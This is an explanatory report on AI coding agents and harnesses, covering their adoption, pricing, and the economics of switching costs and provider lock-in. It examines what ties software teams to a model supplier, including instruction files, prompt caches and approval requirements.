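# Provider lock-in in AI coding tools and concentrated control over the world's software

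## How AI coding tools work and who supplies them

AI coding tools use large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and code, to write, change and check software. GitHub Copilot, the first to reach a wide audience, was released as a preview in June 2021 and suggested the next lines while a programmer typed. The tools of 2025 and 2026 also take on whole tasks, such as fixing a bug, and work through them in many steps with little supervision. A model set up to work this way is called a coding agent. A few companies train the models behind these agents, and most customers access the models over the internet on terms that the companies set and can change.

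### One bug, from request to release

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong tax whenever a customer uses a discount code. A developer opens a coding tool and describes the fault in plain English. This program is called a harness, and it gives the model files, tools and instructions. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are all harnesses. The harness sends the model the developer's request, the project's standing instructions (a text file that explains, say, how to run the tests and which folders to leave alone) and a list of available actions.

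The model usually runs on specialised chips in a data centre that belongs to its provider or to a cloud company. It cannot open or change the shop's files itself. It outputs text, which can include instructions in a fixed format, for example to search the project for the word "discount". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the record of the conversation and sends the whole record back, because the model ordinarily keeps nothing from one call to the next. The model may then output an instruction to open a file, and after that a change to six lines of it. The harness makes the change, runs the shop's tests and returns any error messages. This loop continues until the tests pass or the agent needs a decision from a person. Some products, such as Google's Jules and Cognition's Devin, run the whole loop on a copy of the project in the cloud and give the developer a finished proposal.

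The agent then saves its change as a commit, one recorded step in the project's history, and opens a pull request, a proposal to add commits to the main version. The repository that holds this history is very often on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Automated tests run again, and a colleague may read the change. After the merge, a release system builds the new version and installs it on the shop's servers.

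Code written by agents is often merged without review by a second person. *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), from Amplifying, a research group that tracks the public traces of coding agents, sampled 268 agent pull requests merged in July and August 2026 in established public projects. A person other than the author had reviewed 45.5% of them. The sample is small, and the practice differs widely by tool. Nearly all the pull requests from Copilot's agent had been reviewed, but most of those from Codex and Devin had not.

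### The suppliers and how they sell access

By mid-2026, at least ten companies were shipping models near the front of the field for coding, according to *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta are American, Mistral is French, and DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM) are Chinese. Since June 2024, no model had remained the usual choice of practitioners for more than about six months.

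Close to half of the 58 model releases that Michels and colleagues charted were open-weight. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on their own or rented machines, so customers can only send requests to those models. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately, and other companies can host it and sell access. The maker can stop releasing new versions but has no practical way to take back copies already downloaded. An open-weight release does not necessarily include the training data or the means to reproduce the model.

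The harness often comes from a different company than the model. The table shows which models each main tool can use, according to Michels and colleagues, and the share of professional developers who use the tool at work. The shares come from *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 developers by JetBrains, a company that makes programming editors. The shares overlap because a developer can use several tools.

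| Tool | Supplier | Models it can use | Used at work, May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Anthropic's only | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub (Microsoft) | Several makers' | 21% |
| Codex | OpenAI | Several makers', if configured | 16% |
| Cursor | Anysphere, the target of a takeover by SpaceX | Several makers' | 12% |
| OpenCode | Open-source project | Several makers' | 7% |

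Google's Antigravity had 6%, and JetBrains' own AI products had about 9%. This ranking is recent. In January 2026, Claude Code had 18% and Codex had 3%.

Customers can pay for these tools in several ways, the simplest being a monthly subscription. In mid-2026 Copilot had a free version and paid plans that cost $10 to $100 a month, while Cursor's paid plans cost $20 to $200. These paid plans include credits that customers use up as they call the strongest models, so they have come to resemble metered billing.

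Fully metered billing goes through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one program send requests to another. The provider charges by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. In mid-2026, Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens sent to Claude Opus 4.8 and $25 per million tokens it produced, and twice as much for Claude Fable 5. Agents use many tokens because they resend their growing record on every round. Michels and colleagues describe three developers on OpenClaw, an agent project, who were billed $1,305,088.81 in thirty days for running about a hundred Codex agents at once to review every proposed change.

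Large organisations often buy through a cloud reseller instead. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power and also sell other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, through the customer's existing cloud account. They are also moving into the software around the model. In April 2026, Google combined its separate tools for building, securing and monitoring agents into one product, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to Forrester's *Google Cloud Next 2026* (2026).

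A customer can also use an API key, the secret string that identifies their account, in another company's editor. JetBrains' editors, for instance, run Codex on the customer's own OpenAI key or ChatGPT subscription. Either the editor company or the model company can then end its part of the arrangement. In general, how the customer buys the service determines who can interrupt it. A Claude Code subscriber depends on Anthropic, while a bank that uses Claude through Amazon depends on both Anthropic and Amazon.

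Few commercial products let customers run the whole system in-house. Of 13 agents for which Amplifying found published details for business customers, three could run on the customer's own servers or in a private section of a cloud. Suppliers can also withhold a model from customers willing to pay for it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it offered the model only to eleven launch partners and about forty other organisations that maintain critical infrastructure, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

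### How many developers use the tools, and how much code AI writes

JetBrains found that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. The company quota-sampled by region and reweighted the answers so that its own customers would not dominate them, but it sells AI tools itself. Stack Overflow's *agents on a leash agentic ai remains mostly monitored at work* (2026) reports lower daily use. In the programming question-and-answer site's April survey, 40% of developers used agents daily. The share among all respondents was 37%, up from 14% a year before. A few weeks of growth can hardly explain the gap between 40% and 68%. The two companies recruited different people and asked different questions, and the true daily share for mid-2026 probably lies between their results.

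The share of code written by AI is harder to measure because those who report it count different things. For JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the same 15,000 developers estimated how they had produced their previous month's code. On average, they attributed 47% to agents alone, 38% to their own writing with some AI help and 27% to their own unaided writing. These figures add up to more than 100% because respondents picked from ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. Individual answers varied, and about 22% of developers had agents write more than four-fifths of their code. One in five wrote nothing without AI. Programmers working mainly in C and C++, the languages of much low-level software, still wrote 38% by hand.

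The companies that build the models report higher shares of AI-written code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic counts only lines that it can trace to Claude, and the remainder includes automatically generated files that no person typed, so the 80% is more likely too low than too high. But these firms have early access to the best models and an interest in showing what those models can do, so their figures are a poor guide to AI use in a hospital's or an insurer's software department.

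EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Pichai's 75% figure for Google alongside two surveys. In one, by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. In the other, a poll of 200 American technology managers, two-thirds put AI's share at between 51% and 75% of weekly output. The three figures cover different populations and use different definitions, so they can't be meaningfully averaged.

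Repository data can be used to check self-reports. GitHub can see much of this activity directly. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that, by GitHub's count, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, some 110 million of them, up from 17% in March. This count includes proposals that people later rewrote or rejected. Amplifying looked for the signatures that agents leave in public and found them on 22% of public pull requests across 32 programming languages in July. That figure is a minimum, because Codex leaves no mark when it runs on a developer's own machine and much of Cursor's work carries the developer's name.

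Coding agents are much more common in new projects than in old ones. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports agents' configuration files or signatures in 72% to 76% of 12,794 GitHub projects begun after August 2025, against 26% to 33% of older projects. Many of the new projects are themselves AI tools, which inflates the contrast. Recorded AI use is lower in the old shared components that other software depends on. The blog post *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the most widely used of these and reports that the share of commits with declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The analyst firm RedMonk examined about 24,000 commits to fifteen critical open-source projects from the first half of 2026 and could prove machine authorship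 for under 1%. Developers need not declare their use of AI, so both figures understate it. Agents write a large part of new code, but the shared components it depends on are, as far as anyone can show, still mostly written by people.

### Written with AI, or dependent on it

None of these figures measure how much software people could no longer maintain if the models disappeared, because code written by AI doesn't necessarily need AI to maintain it. If the provider disappeared the day after the repair to the discount code, the shop would still take orders. The six changed lines are ordinary code, and a programmer who had never seen an AI tool could read and change them.

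Dependence also grows with the volume of code the tools produce. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company reports that human review has become a bottleneck, though it adds that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors at the company, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. A team that relies on an agent for this much maintenance may not be able to do it by hand later. Dependence grows too when developers do not read the code. In "vibe coding", a practice the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named in February 2025, they judge a program by running it, so if it breaks when no agent is available, nobody knows how it works. Michels and colleagues also find some evidence that programmers' skills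 fade with use of the tools.

Anthropic, one of the world's heaviest users of AI coding tools, has published the closest thing to a measurement of reliance on them, though only for its own work. According to International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026), the company graded its research and engineering work by AI's role in it. In August 2026, Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and led 26% of it, up from under 1% in February. None of the work ran without people. Surveys of authorship cannot replace a direct test of reliance, which would take the tools away from a team for a month and record what work stopped.

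### Three claims about reliance

Reliance on a few model suppliers raises three concerns, and the evidence may be stronger for some than for others.

Reliance on AI coding tools gives their providers leverage. Leverage is the power to get something from others by threatening a loss that would hurt them more than it would hurt whoever makes the threat. A provider might use it to raise prices or dictate terms, and a government with authority over the provider might use it against another country. The threat works only if customers have no good substitute readily available and the provider can bear the loss of their business.

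A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops everything that depends on it. An outage, a bankruptcy or a flaw in a widely used model could halt work at thousands of companies at once, or put the same mistake into all their products, even if nobody intends harm.

The remaining claim is that customers' reliance on a model makes its provider slower to withdraw it, and officials slower to order its withdrawal, if the provider discovers that it is dangerous. Withdrawing a widely used model will disrupt customers who have built their work around it, which is a concern for both the provider and officials. The provider will also lose revenue.

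A provider has much less leverage over customers who can easily switch suppliers, because they can leave if it raises prices. This ease of switching is far less help in a sudden outage, when customers have no time to move.

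## Switching costs and lock-in

Switching costs weaken a customer's threat to leave a supplier. Economists have studied these costs closely since the 1980s, in markets such as bank accounts, photocopier repairs and air travel. Suppliers often gain less from them than one might expect, because they compete to sign up customers in the hope of profiting once those customers are locked in.

### What counts as a switching cost

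A switching cost arises when a customer has made an investment that works only with its current supplier and would have to repeat it for a new one. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the subject, gives equipment, a working relationship and the effort of learning a product as examples. For a software team, the investment might be instruction files written for one coding tool, a security review of one provider, or developers' experience of what a particular AI model does well.

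Some of these costs arise only once. A team that has learned two tools can return to the old one without retraining. Other costs, such as closing one account and opening another, recur with every switch. Switching costs can also be purely contractual. As with frequent-flyer points, a discount that grows with past spending makes leaving expensive, even though the move itself takes no extra work.

A customer is locked in when it stays with a worse or more expensive supplier because of the cost of switching. Economists often use the term more broadly. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) treats large switching costs as locking in a buyer from the first purchase, even if the buyer would choose the same supplier again. Under the narrower definition, a team with high switching costs is not locked in until it turns down a better offer because of those costs.

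Customers also stay for other reasons, which can look the same from outside. A team may prefer the product and would stay even if moving were free, or it may stay out of habit. Farrell and Klemperer describe an analysis of breakfast cereal purchases in which households behaved as if changing brands cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the cereals, although changing cereals involves no contract or retraining. Farrell and Klemperer accept that switching costs may be psychological, and habit is hard to tell from other switching costs in purchase data. The remedies differ, however, since a common file format would help a team move its settings but would do little about habit.

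A product has network effects if each user gains more from it, and has more reason to adopt it, as more people use it. Telephones have direct network effects, while operating systems have indirect ones, because a large number of users attracts more software. A popular harness may attract more plug-ins in the same way. A team that faces only a switching cost can leave on its own, and a rival can win it over by covering that cost, but a team that benefits from other users also has to consider whether they will move.

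### What an incumbent can charge

Suppose two providers have equally good tools and can each serve a developer for $200 a month. A team of 100 developers already uses one of them. Switching to the other would cost a one-time $120,000 for rewriting settings, testing and lost working time. This illustrative figure assumes that the team chooses when to move and keeps the old tool running in the meantime. A sudden loss of access would probably cost more.

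Suppose a rival offers its service at cost, $200 per developer per month, and moving a team of 100 developers to it costs $120,000. If the team plans 12 months ahead, the cost of moving comes to $100 per developer per month, so the incumbent can charge up to $300 before the team saves money by leaving. If the team plans 24 months ahead, the cost of moving comes to $50 and the limit is $250. In general, the highest price the incumbent can charge is c + S/(N × T), where c is the rival's monthly price per developer, S the cost of moving, N the number of developers and T the number of months the team plans ahead.

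The incumbent collects an extra $120,000 in both cases. But a team that plans only 12 months ahead will pay that amount again if it repeats the same calculation a year later. After two years, it will have paid twice what leaving would have cost.

### Discounts before the price rise

Before the team chose a provider, both providers wanted its business. In the simplest economic model of switching costs, which Farrell and Klemperer set out, two identical sellers compete for one buyer over two periods and cannot commit to future prices.

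Each period is a year. In year two, the provider that has the team charges $300 per developer per month and earns $120,000 above its costs. In year one, both providers expect this profit, and each would rather give up part of it than lose the team. They undercut each other until the year-one price falls to $100, at which the winner loses $120,000 over the year. The team then pays $120,000 for the first year and $360,000 for the second, the same total as for two years at $200.

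| | Monthly price per developer, year one | Monthly price per developer, year two | Team's two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving is free | $200 | $200 | $480,000 |
| Moving costs $120,000 and providers compete in year one | $100 | $300 | $480,000 |
| Moving costs $120,000 and no provider discounts in year one | $200 | $300 | $600,000 |

Farrell and Klemperer call the pattern in the middle row "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. They warn against judging each price in such a market on its own. Pricing below cost may be an ordinary way to compete for a customer's future business, and a high price later does not prove the customer has lost overall.

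The two-period model also exaggerates the later price rise, because nothing happens after year two. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Switching Costs*, model a monthly internet subscription that continues indefinitely. A rival can then recover a discount in later months, so it offers new customers a discount equal to their full switching cost. This limits the incumbent's markup to r/(1 + r) times the switching cost, where r is the monthly interest rate. In the example, with a switching cost of $1,200 per developer and an interest rate of 1% a month, the markup is about $12 and the price is $212. The incumbent can charge $300 only if the rival offers nothing towards the switching cost.

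### Where the result breaks down

The unchanged total of $480,000 depends on assumptions that real markets only partly meet. One is that the providers look ahead, since they offer the year-one discount to earn profit in year two. The buyer doesn't need foresight when the providers are identical, because it can take the lowest price in year one. A provider that is short of cash will value the future profit less and offer a smaller discount. Farrell and Klemperer cite evidence that in recessions the supermarket chains under the most financial strain raised their prices relative to other chains.

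A buyer's foresight matters when the providers' costs differ. Suppose that in year two one provider can serve a developer for $200 a month but the other needs $240. If the cheaper provider already has the team as a customer, it can charge $340, because its rival cannot go below $240. If the costlier provider has the team, it can charge only $300. That is $60 above its cost, so it will bid no lower than $140 in year one. A team that looks only at the first year will let the cheaper provider win with a price just under $140, and will then pay $340. A team that looks ahead will see that the costlier provider's $140 followed by $300 is a better deal, and will accept the cheaper provider only at $100. Failing to look ahead costs the team $40 per developer per month in year one, or $48,000 over the year.

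The example also assumes that the tools are equally good, so nobody has a reason to move, and nobody pays the cost of moving or puts up with a worse tool. Now suppose that in year two the rival's tool becomes worth $60 a month more to each developer. The incumbent can keep the team at any price up to $240. The team is right to stay, because the better tool would bring it $72,000 over the year and moving would cost $120,000, but it is locked in and goes without the better tool. Farrell and Klemperer add that suppliers can exploit captive customers through low quality as well as high prices. This could also affect how much effort a provider puts into safety.

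The result also requires competition in year one. If only one provider has an AI model good enough for the team's work, it has no reason to offer a discount. The number of rivals also matters later. In one model that Farrell and Klemperer discuss, two sellers both keep some profit from switching costs, because a customer who leaves one can only go to the other. With three or more sellers of the same product, competition for the customers who switch removes that profit.

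Economists disagree about whether switching costs keep new competitors out. Klemperer's *Entry Deterrence in Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) showed that a large customer base or high switching costs can deny a newcomer the customers it needs. Farrell and Shapiro's *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (1988) found that the firm with attached customers typically concentrates on them and leaves new buyers to its rival, which encourages entry. Both findings can hold, depending on how many customers the newcomer needs. A newcomer that can cover its costs with new buyers alone can enter easily, but one that must also win over many existing customers cannot. A company selling a harness is closer to the first case, and a company that has to pay for training a leading AI model is closer to the second.

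Discounts also have limits. If moving cost the team $300,000, the year-one price would have to be minus $50, and a provider that paid people to use its product would attract customers who took the money and left. Providers may also spend their expected profits on advertising and sales staff, which doesn't lower the customer's bill. The model also assumes a fixed amount of use, but customers who pay by the token can use more or less. In Klemperer's example, printers are cheap and ink is expensive, so buyers choose a better printer than they need and then print too little.

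### Better models, new customers and second suppliers

Fast improvement can break lock-in or prolong it, depending on how long a rival's lead lasts. If the incumbent charges $200 and the lead lasts a year, the cost of switching comes to $100 per developer per month, and a team will switch if the rival's tool is worth more than that extra. Leads among AI models have recently lasted about six months at most, and over six months the switching cost comes to $200 per developer per month. A team will therefore switch to a rival with a $150 advantage if the rival is likely to stay ahead for a year, but not if the incumbent is likely to catch up in six months. When leads are this short, a team can be right to decline every switch and still spend much of its time using the second-best tool.

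Customers who may soon leave are also worth less to a provider, so providers offer them smaller early discounts. Farrell and Klemperer describe a market with free entry in which, every year, existing customers pay exactly one switching cost more than new ones. Leaving interest aside, if a customer has a 90% chance of still being in the market a year later, new customers in the example pay $110 a month and existing ones pay $210. If the chance is 50%, new customers pay $150 and existing ones pay $250.

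The arrival of new customers matters most when a provider charges everyone the same price. The provider must then choose between a low price that wins new customers and a high price that earns more from existing ones, a trade-off central to *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1995). Growth favours the low price, and in the model in *Multiperiod Competition with Switching Costs* (Beggs and Klemperer), faster growth lowers prices, but they remain higher than they would be without switching costs.

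Until May 1993, an American business that changed its telephone company lost its toll-free 800 number, which it had often printed on its stationery and advertisements. Regulators then made the numbers portable, while still requiring telephone companies to charge new and existing customers the same price. Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* compared toll-free prices with those of ordinary long-distance services, which had always been portable, and estimated that portability cut toll-free prices by about 14% for the average customer and by more on larger contracts. Toll-free traffic grew almost ninefold between 1985 and 1999, so rapid growth had not protected customers from the effect of switching costs.

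Use of AI models is growing much faster than that. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. But much of the growth may come from existing customers who have started using agents, and their extra use gives a provider no reason to keep prices low for new customers.

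Switching costs can lower prices if they are small. *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices* (Cabral, 2012) models two sellers competing indefinitely for buyers whose tastes change, where each seller can charge its own customers and its rival's customers different prices. A small switching cost lets the current supplier charge a little more and forces the rival to charge a little less. Buyers are about equally likely to choose either, so these changes cancel out on average. But winning a customer is now more valuable, so both sellers cut their prices. If the switching cost is large, most customers stay and pay the higher price, and the average price rises. Farrell and Klemperer had concluded that switching costs more often raise prices. Whether they raise or lower the price of coding tools depends largely on how large the costs are and how evenly matched the providers are.

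A team can also lower its own switching cost by multi-homing, or using two or more suppliers at the same time. Suppose that keeping a second tool in regular use cuts the cost of a full move from $120,000 to $30,000. The incumbent's highest price then falls from $300 to $225, which saves the team up to $90,000 a year. The second tool is worth keeping if it costs less than the team saves. A team that has not yet chosen a provider would pay the same two-year total of $480,000 with or without a second tool, because the providers would also offer it a smaller discount in year one. Its price would be $175 in the first year and $225 in the second. It could still move work to whichever tool was better at the time, a benefit the example leaves out because it assumes equal products.

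### Price changes in coding tools

GitHub gave Copilot's business customers extra usage credits in June, July and August 2026. According to DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026), the monthly allowance per user then fell from $30 to $19 on the Business plan and from $70 to $39 on the Enterprise plan. Subscription prices did not change, so customers got 37% to 44% less in credits for the same price. This is consistent with the theory that sellers offer low prices at first and charge more once customers are locked in, but promotions also end in markets where customers can leave freely.

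A rising bill is weak evidence that a provider is exploiting lock-in. Rojas (2026), in *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*, reports that the typical cost of Claude Code at large companies had more than doubled from about $6 a day. Developers were using more tokens in longer and more automated sessions, so the bill could have doubled without any change in the price of a token. Stronger evidence would be a provider charging existing customers more than new ones for the same service, or raising prices faster than its costs rose, though outsiders seldom know those costs.

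There are also signs that customers can leave and that suppliers know it. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some companies left Cursor when its prices rose, and that others moved to open-source harnesses, which cut bills by up to 97%. The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and others offered new discounts on AI products as customers became choosier. TokenPlans' *Changelog* (2026), a public log of changes to AI coding subscriptions, classed six of Cursor's nine changes in the 90 days to late September as improvements for customers and none as worse. However, the log doesn't weigh changes by size, and it lists two improvements and nothing worse for Copilot over a period that includes the cut in business credits.

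### Two hard cases

A team may stay with a provider because its tool is better. Suppose the tool is worth $40 a month more to each developer than a rival that costs $200 a month, and that moving would again cost $120,000, which works out to $100 a month per developer. At any price up to $240, the team would choose the tool even if moving were free, so it is not locked in. Between $240 and $340, the rival is the better deal and the team stays only because of the cost of moving. Above $340, it leaves. The provider's records would show a retained customer at both $230 and $330. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the team would still choose the tool if moving were free.

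A team might be able to switch providers for $6,000 and save $60,000 a year, but never compare its provider with any other. It overpays, and its provider profits, because it hasn't looked at the alternatives, not because switching is too expensive. Economists call the effort of finding out what is on offer a search cost. Unlike a switching cost, it affects a customer's first purchase as well as later ones.

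Switching costs and search costs differ in what makes customers move. Customers with switching costs compare all the alternatives, so a big improvement in a rival product can draw them away. Customers with search costs do not look at rivals and respond only to how well their current choice suits them. One study that Farrell and Klemperer cite applied this difference to television viewing records and found that 72% of viewers behaved as if they had switching costs and 28% as if they had search costs. The distinction is less clear for software teams, because testing a rival tool on a company's own code may take weeks, and that work, unlike reading a price list, is part of the cost of moving. A sharp price rise may prompt a team that has never compared providers to do so, and that team could then leave within weeks, whereas a locked-in team has already compared them and stayed.

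## What ties a software team to its provider

Some of the things that tie a software team to its provider are much harder to move than others. A rival's tool can often read a team's instruction files unchanged, but a security review of one provider is of little use for the next. Changing models is also easier in some tools than in others. A team that uses Cursor or GitHub Copilot can pick another company's model from a menu and keep the rest of its setup. Claude Code runs only Anthropic's models, so a team that wants to switch to an OpenAI model has to replace the tool as well.

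Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, calls this kind of dependence "software production lock-in". It occurs when an organisation fits its development knowledge, agent workflows, tests and context files to one AI model or platform. Schieferdecker distinguishes it from system lock-in, which ties finished software to a platform, and infrastructure lock-in, which ties an organisation's technical infrastructure to particular providers. If the online shop with the tax bug could not move its servers, it could have infrastructure lock-in, and customers would notice. Software production lock-in would affect only the team's ability to fix the next bug with another company's model. Schieferdecker draws on cloud computing research and does not measure how strong the dependence is. The term also covers teams that would choose the same provider again.

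### Instruction files, skills and tool connections

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding harnesses in July 2026. Four came from model companies (Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral's Vibe) and seven were open-source projects. The researchers had examined eight of them in April, so they could also see what had changed in three months.

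Instruction files are the easiest thing to move because they are plain text. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md, and Codex, Vibe and OpenCode read AGENTS.md. A team can often move its instructions by copying the file under a new name. It may have to edit lines that mention one harness's commands, but instructions for running the tests are just as useful to any model.

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts. The shop might have one for adding a payment method. Nine of the eleven harnesses support skills, and almost all use the same format, a file named SKILL.md with a short header that gives the skill's name and purpose. Six of them look for skills in the same folder. OpenCode also searches Claude Code's own folders, so a skill installed for Claude Code works in OpenCode unchanged. Some harnesses add their own features. Claude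 Code, for example, can load a skill automatically when the model touches certain files. Another harness may not support that setting, and the team would then have to call up the skill by hand.

Hooks are harder to move. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a set moment, such as before each file change, and teams use hooks to block risky actions. Nine of the eleven harnesses have them, but in several forms. Codex has copied Claude Code's event names exactly, so a Claude Code hook should need little change to run in Codex. To run it in OpenCode, a developer would have to rewrite it as a function in a plug-in. Plug-ins, which bundle skills, hooks and tool connections, are easier to move between harnesses that share a format. Codex and OpenHands, an open-source harness, accept plug-ins written for Claude Code.

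Eight of the eleven harnesses support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to outside tools such as a database or a bug tracker. A team that has written an MCP server, the program on the tool's side of the connection, can use it with all eight. The developers of Pi, a minimal open-source harness, reject the protocol and recommend ordinary command-line programs, which any harness that can run commands can also use. The connection is therefore easy to move to another harness, but Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the credentials and access rules attached to it are not. Somebody has to issue new keys and decide again what the agent may read and change.

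Suppliers have a commercial reason to make their tools read each other's formats, because an import tool removes part of a new customer's switching costs without a cash discount. In the examples that Barbaste and colleagues give, suppliers mostly copy the formats of Claude Code, the tool with the most professional users. This makes Claude Code easier to leave than a harness whose formats nobody copies. It also means that Anthropic could change its plug-in format and leave its rivals to catch up.

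### Session history and the prompt cache

A long session holds a record of what the agent has read, tried and learned about a problem. Taboga lists this history among the things that are hard to move between providers, but providers have begun to change that. Codex includes an importer that finds Claude Code's session files on a developer's machine and converts them into its own format. It also offers to translate Claude Code's settings. The importer works on local files, so it would not help with sessions that a product such as Devin keeps in the cloud.

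A moved session still loses its prompt cache. Before a model can continue a text, it has to process every token already there. The provider can keep the results in this cache for a while and reuse them if the next request begins with exactly the same text. Caching matters a great deal for agents because they resend their growing record on every round. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, measured the saving with a small open model on a laptop's graphics chip. With about 65,000 tokens of history, a request took 48.1 seconds without the cache and 0.21 seconds with it, and the computing cost fell by a factor of 237. A different model cannot use the cached results because they are the original model's intermediate calculations.

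Lu and colleagues then measured what a customer loses by leaving a cache behind. They sent identical histories to two low-cost Chinese services, with DeepSeek's flash model as the current provider and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-flash as the new one. They ran twenty rounds each with histories of 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens. In every round, each service received the text once without a cache and then twice with one, for a total of 120 uncached and 240 cached requests. Both services match stored text in blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the researchers put a marker unique to the round into every sentence to prevent matches with earlier rounds. Usage records showed that all of the cached requests and none of the uncached ones had drawn on a cache.

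The table compares the new provider's charge for the first request after a move with two charges from the current provider.

| Length of history | Compared with the current provider's charge with a cache | Compared with the current provider's charge without a cache |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1,225% higher | 46.8% lower |
| 100,000 tokens | 2,412% higher | 44.3% lower |
| 200,000 tokens | 2,529% higher | 44.2% lower |

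At 100,000 tokens, the first request to Qwen cost about 25 times as much as another request to DeepSeek would have. Qwen splits the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens as DeepSeek does, and its price for uncached input is about 20 times DeepSeek's peak price for cached input, which together make a ratio of about 28. The measured ratio is a little lower because each request also contains a new question and an answer, which DeepSeek bills at full price. Their cost doesn't depend on the length of the history, so they make up a larger share of the bill in a short session, and the premium at 10,000 tokens is only about half as large.

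The right-hand column shows why Lu and colleagues find no penalty from the new provider. Suppose DeepSeek charges 1 unit to read the 100,000-token history from its cache. Its cached price is 2% of its full price, so it would charge about 50 units to process the same history afresh. Qwen would charge about 28. A team that switches pays 28 units instead of 1, but it would pay 50 if it stayed and its cache expired. Switching is more expensive only because the team loses its cache.

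The 44% saving comes from the two companies' price lists. By the same measurements, a team that moved in the other direction, from Qwen to DeepSeek, would pay about 80% more than Qwen charges for an uncached history. Qwen's cached price is 12.5% of its full price, so a customer who leaves Qwen gives up a much smaller cache discount than one who leaves DeepSeek.

Losing the cache costs little. At Qwen's price of 0.8 yuan per million tokens, processing the longest history again cost roughly three US cents. At the $5 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.8, it would cost about $1. If 100 developers each moved one long session, the team would pay about $100, compared with $120,000 for the whole move in the earlier example. It would pay this once per session, because the new provider builds its own cache from the first request. The loss can cost more for a team that keeps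 passing one long task back and forth between two providers, because a cache may have expired each time the work returns. Such a team can avoid most of the cost by giving each provider whole tasks.

Lu and colleagues propose that a new provider should charge less for the older parts of a transferred history. With a 5% discount for each round of age, a history built up over ten equal rounds would cost 19.7% less to move. No provider offers this discount, and the new provider would need signed proof of each part's age.

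### Prompts and tests fitted to one model

Harness makers spend a lot of effort fitting their harnesses to particular models. OpenCode has nine base prompts for different model families, and it gives OpenAI's models one format for editing files and other companies' models another. Aider, an older open-source harness, has a registry of settings for more than 350 models. A company that builds its own agents does similar work on a smaller scale, wording its prompts to curb one model's unwanted behavior and writing tests around what that model usually does.

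No import tool can convert prompts tuned for one model to work with another. The team has to run the new model on its own tasks, read the failures and adjust the prompts until the results are good enough. How hard this is depends heavily on the quality of the team's tests. A test that checks whether an online shop charges the right tax works with any model, but the team has to rewrite a test that compares an answer's wording with the old model's answer.

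A team has to do some of the work of adapting its prompts to new models even if it stays with its provider. Providers replace their models every few months, and a prompt that suited the old model may not suit its successor. Within one quarter, Gemini CLI moved its default from one generation of Google's models to the next, and OpenAI dropped several rules from the prompts for its newest models in Codex. If a team is about to adopt its provider's next model, the switching cost of its prompts is therefore only the extra work that a rival's model would require.

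Barbaste and colleagues found in July that three harnesses that support many companies' models, Hermes, Pi and OpenCode, could still use each provider's special features, such as its caching system. They did so by including separate code for each provider. In April, Barbaste and colleagues had inferred that such a harness has to settle for the features that all the providers share. A provider's own harness still has an advantage on the day a model comes out. OpenAI, for example, sends Codex the prompts for each model from its servers, so it can adjust them without waiting for customers to install a new version.

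### Approval, contracts and habits

Banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies require a supplier to provide documented handling of their data, a right to audit, storage in a particular country and a company they can hold liable, as Taboga describes. Approval of one provider does not carry over to another. An open-weight model does not come with a company to hold liable, although a customer with the staff and hardware can run the model on its own servers. Some customers may never approve a Chinese provider, since Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence.

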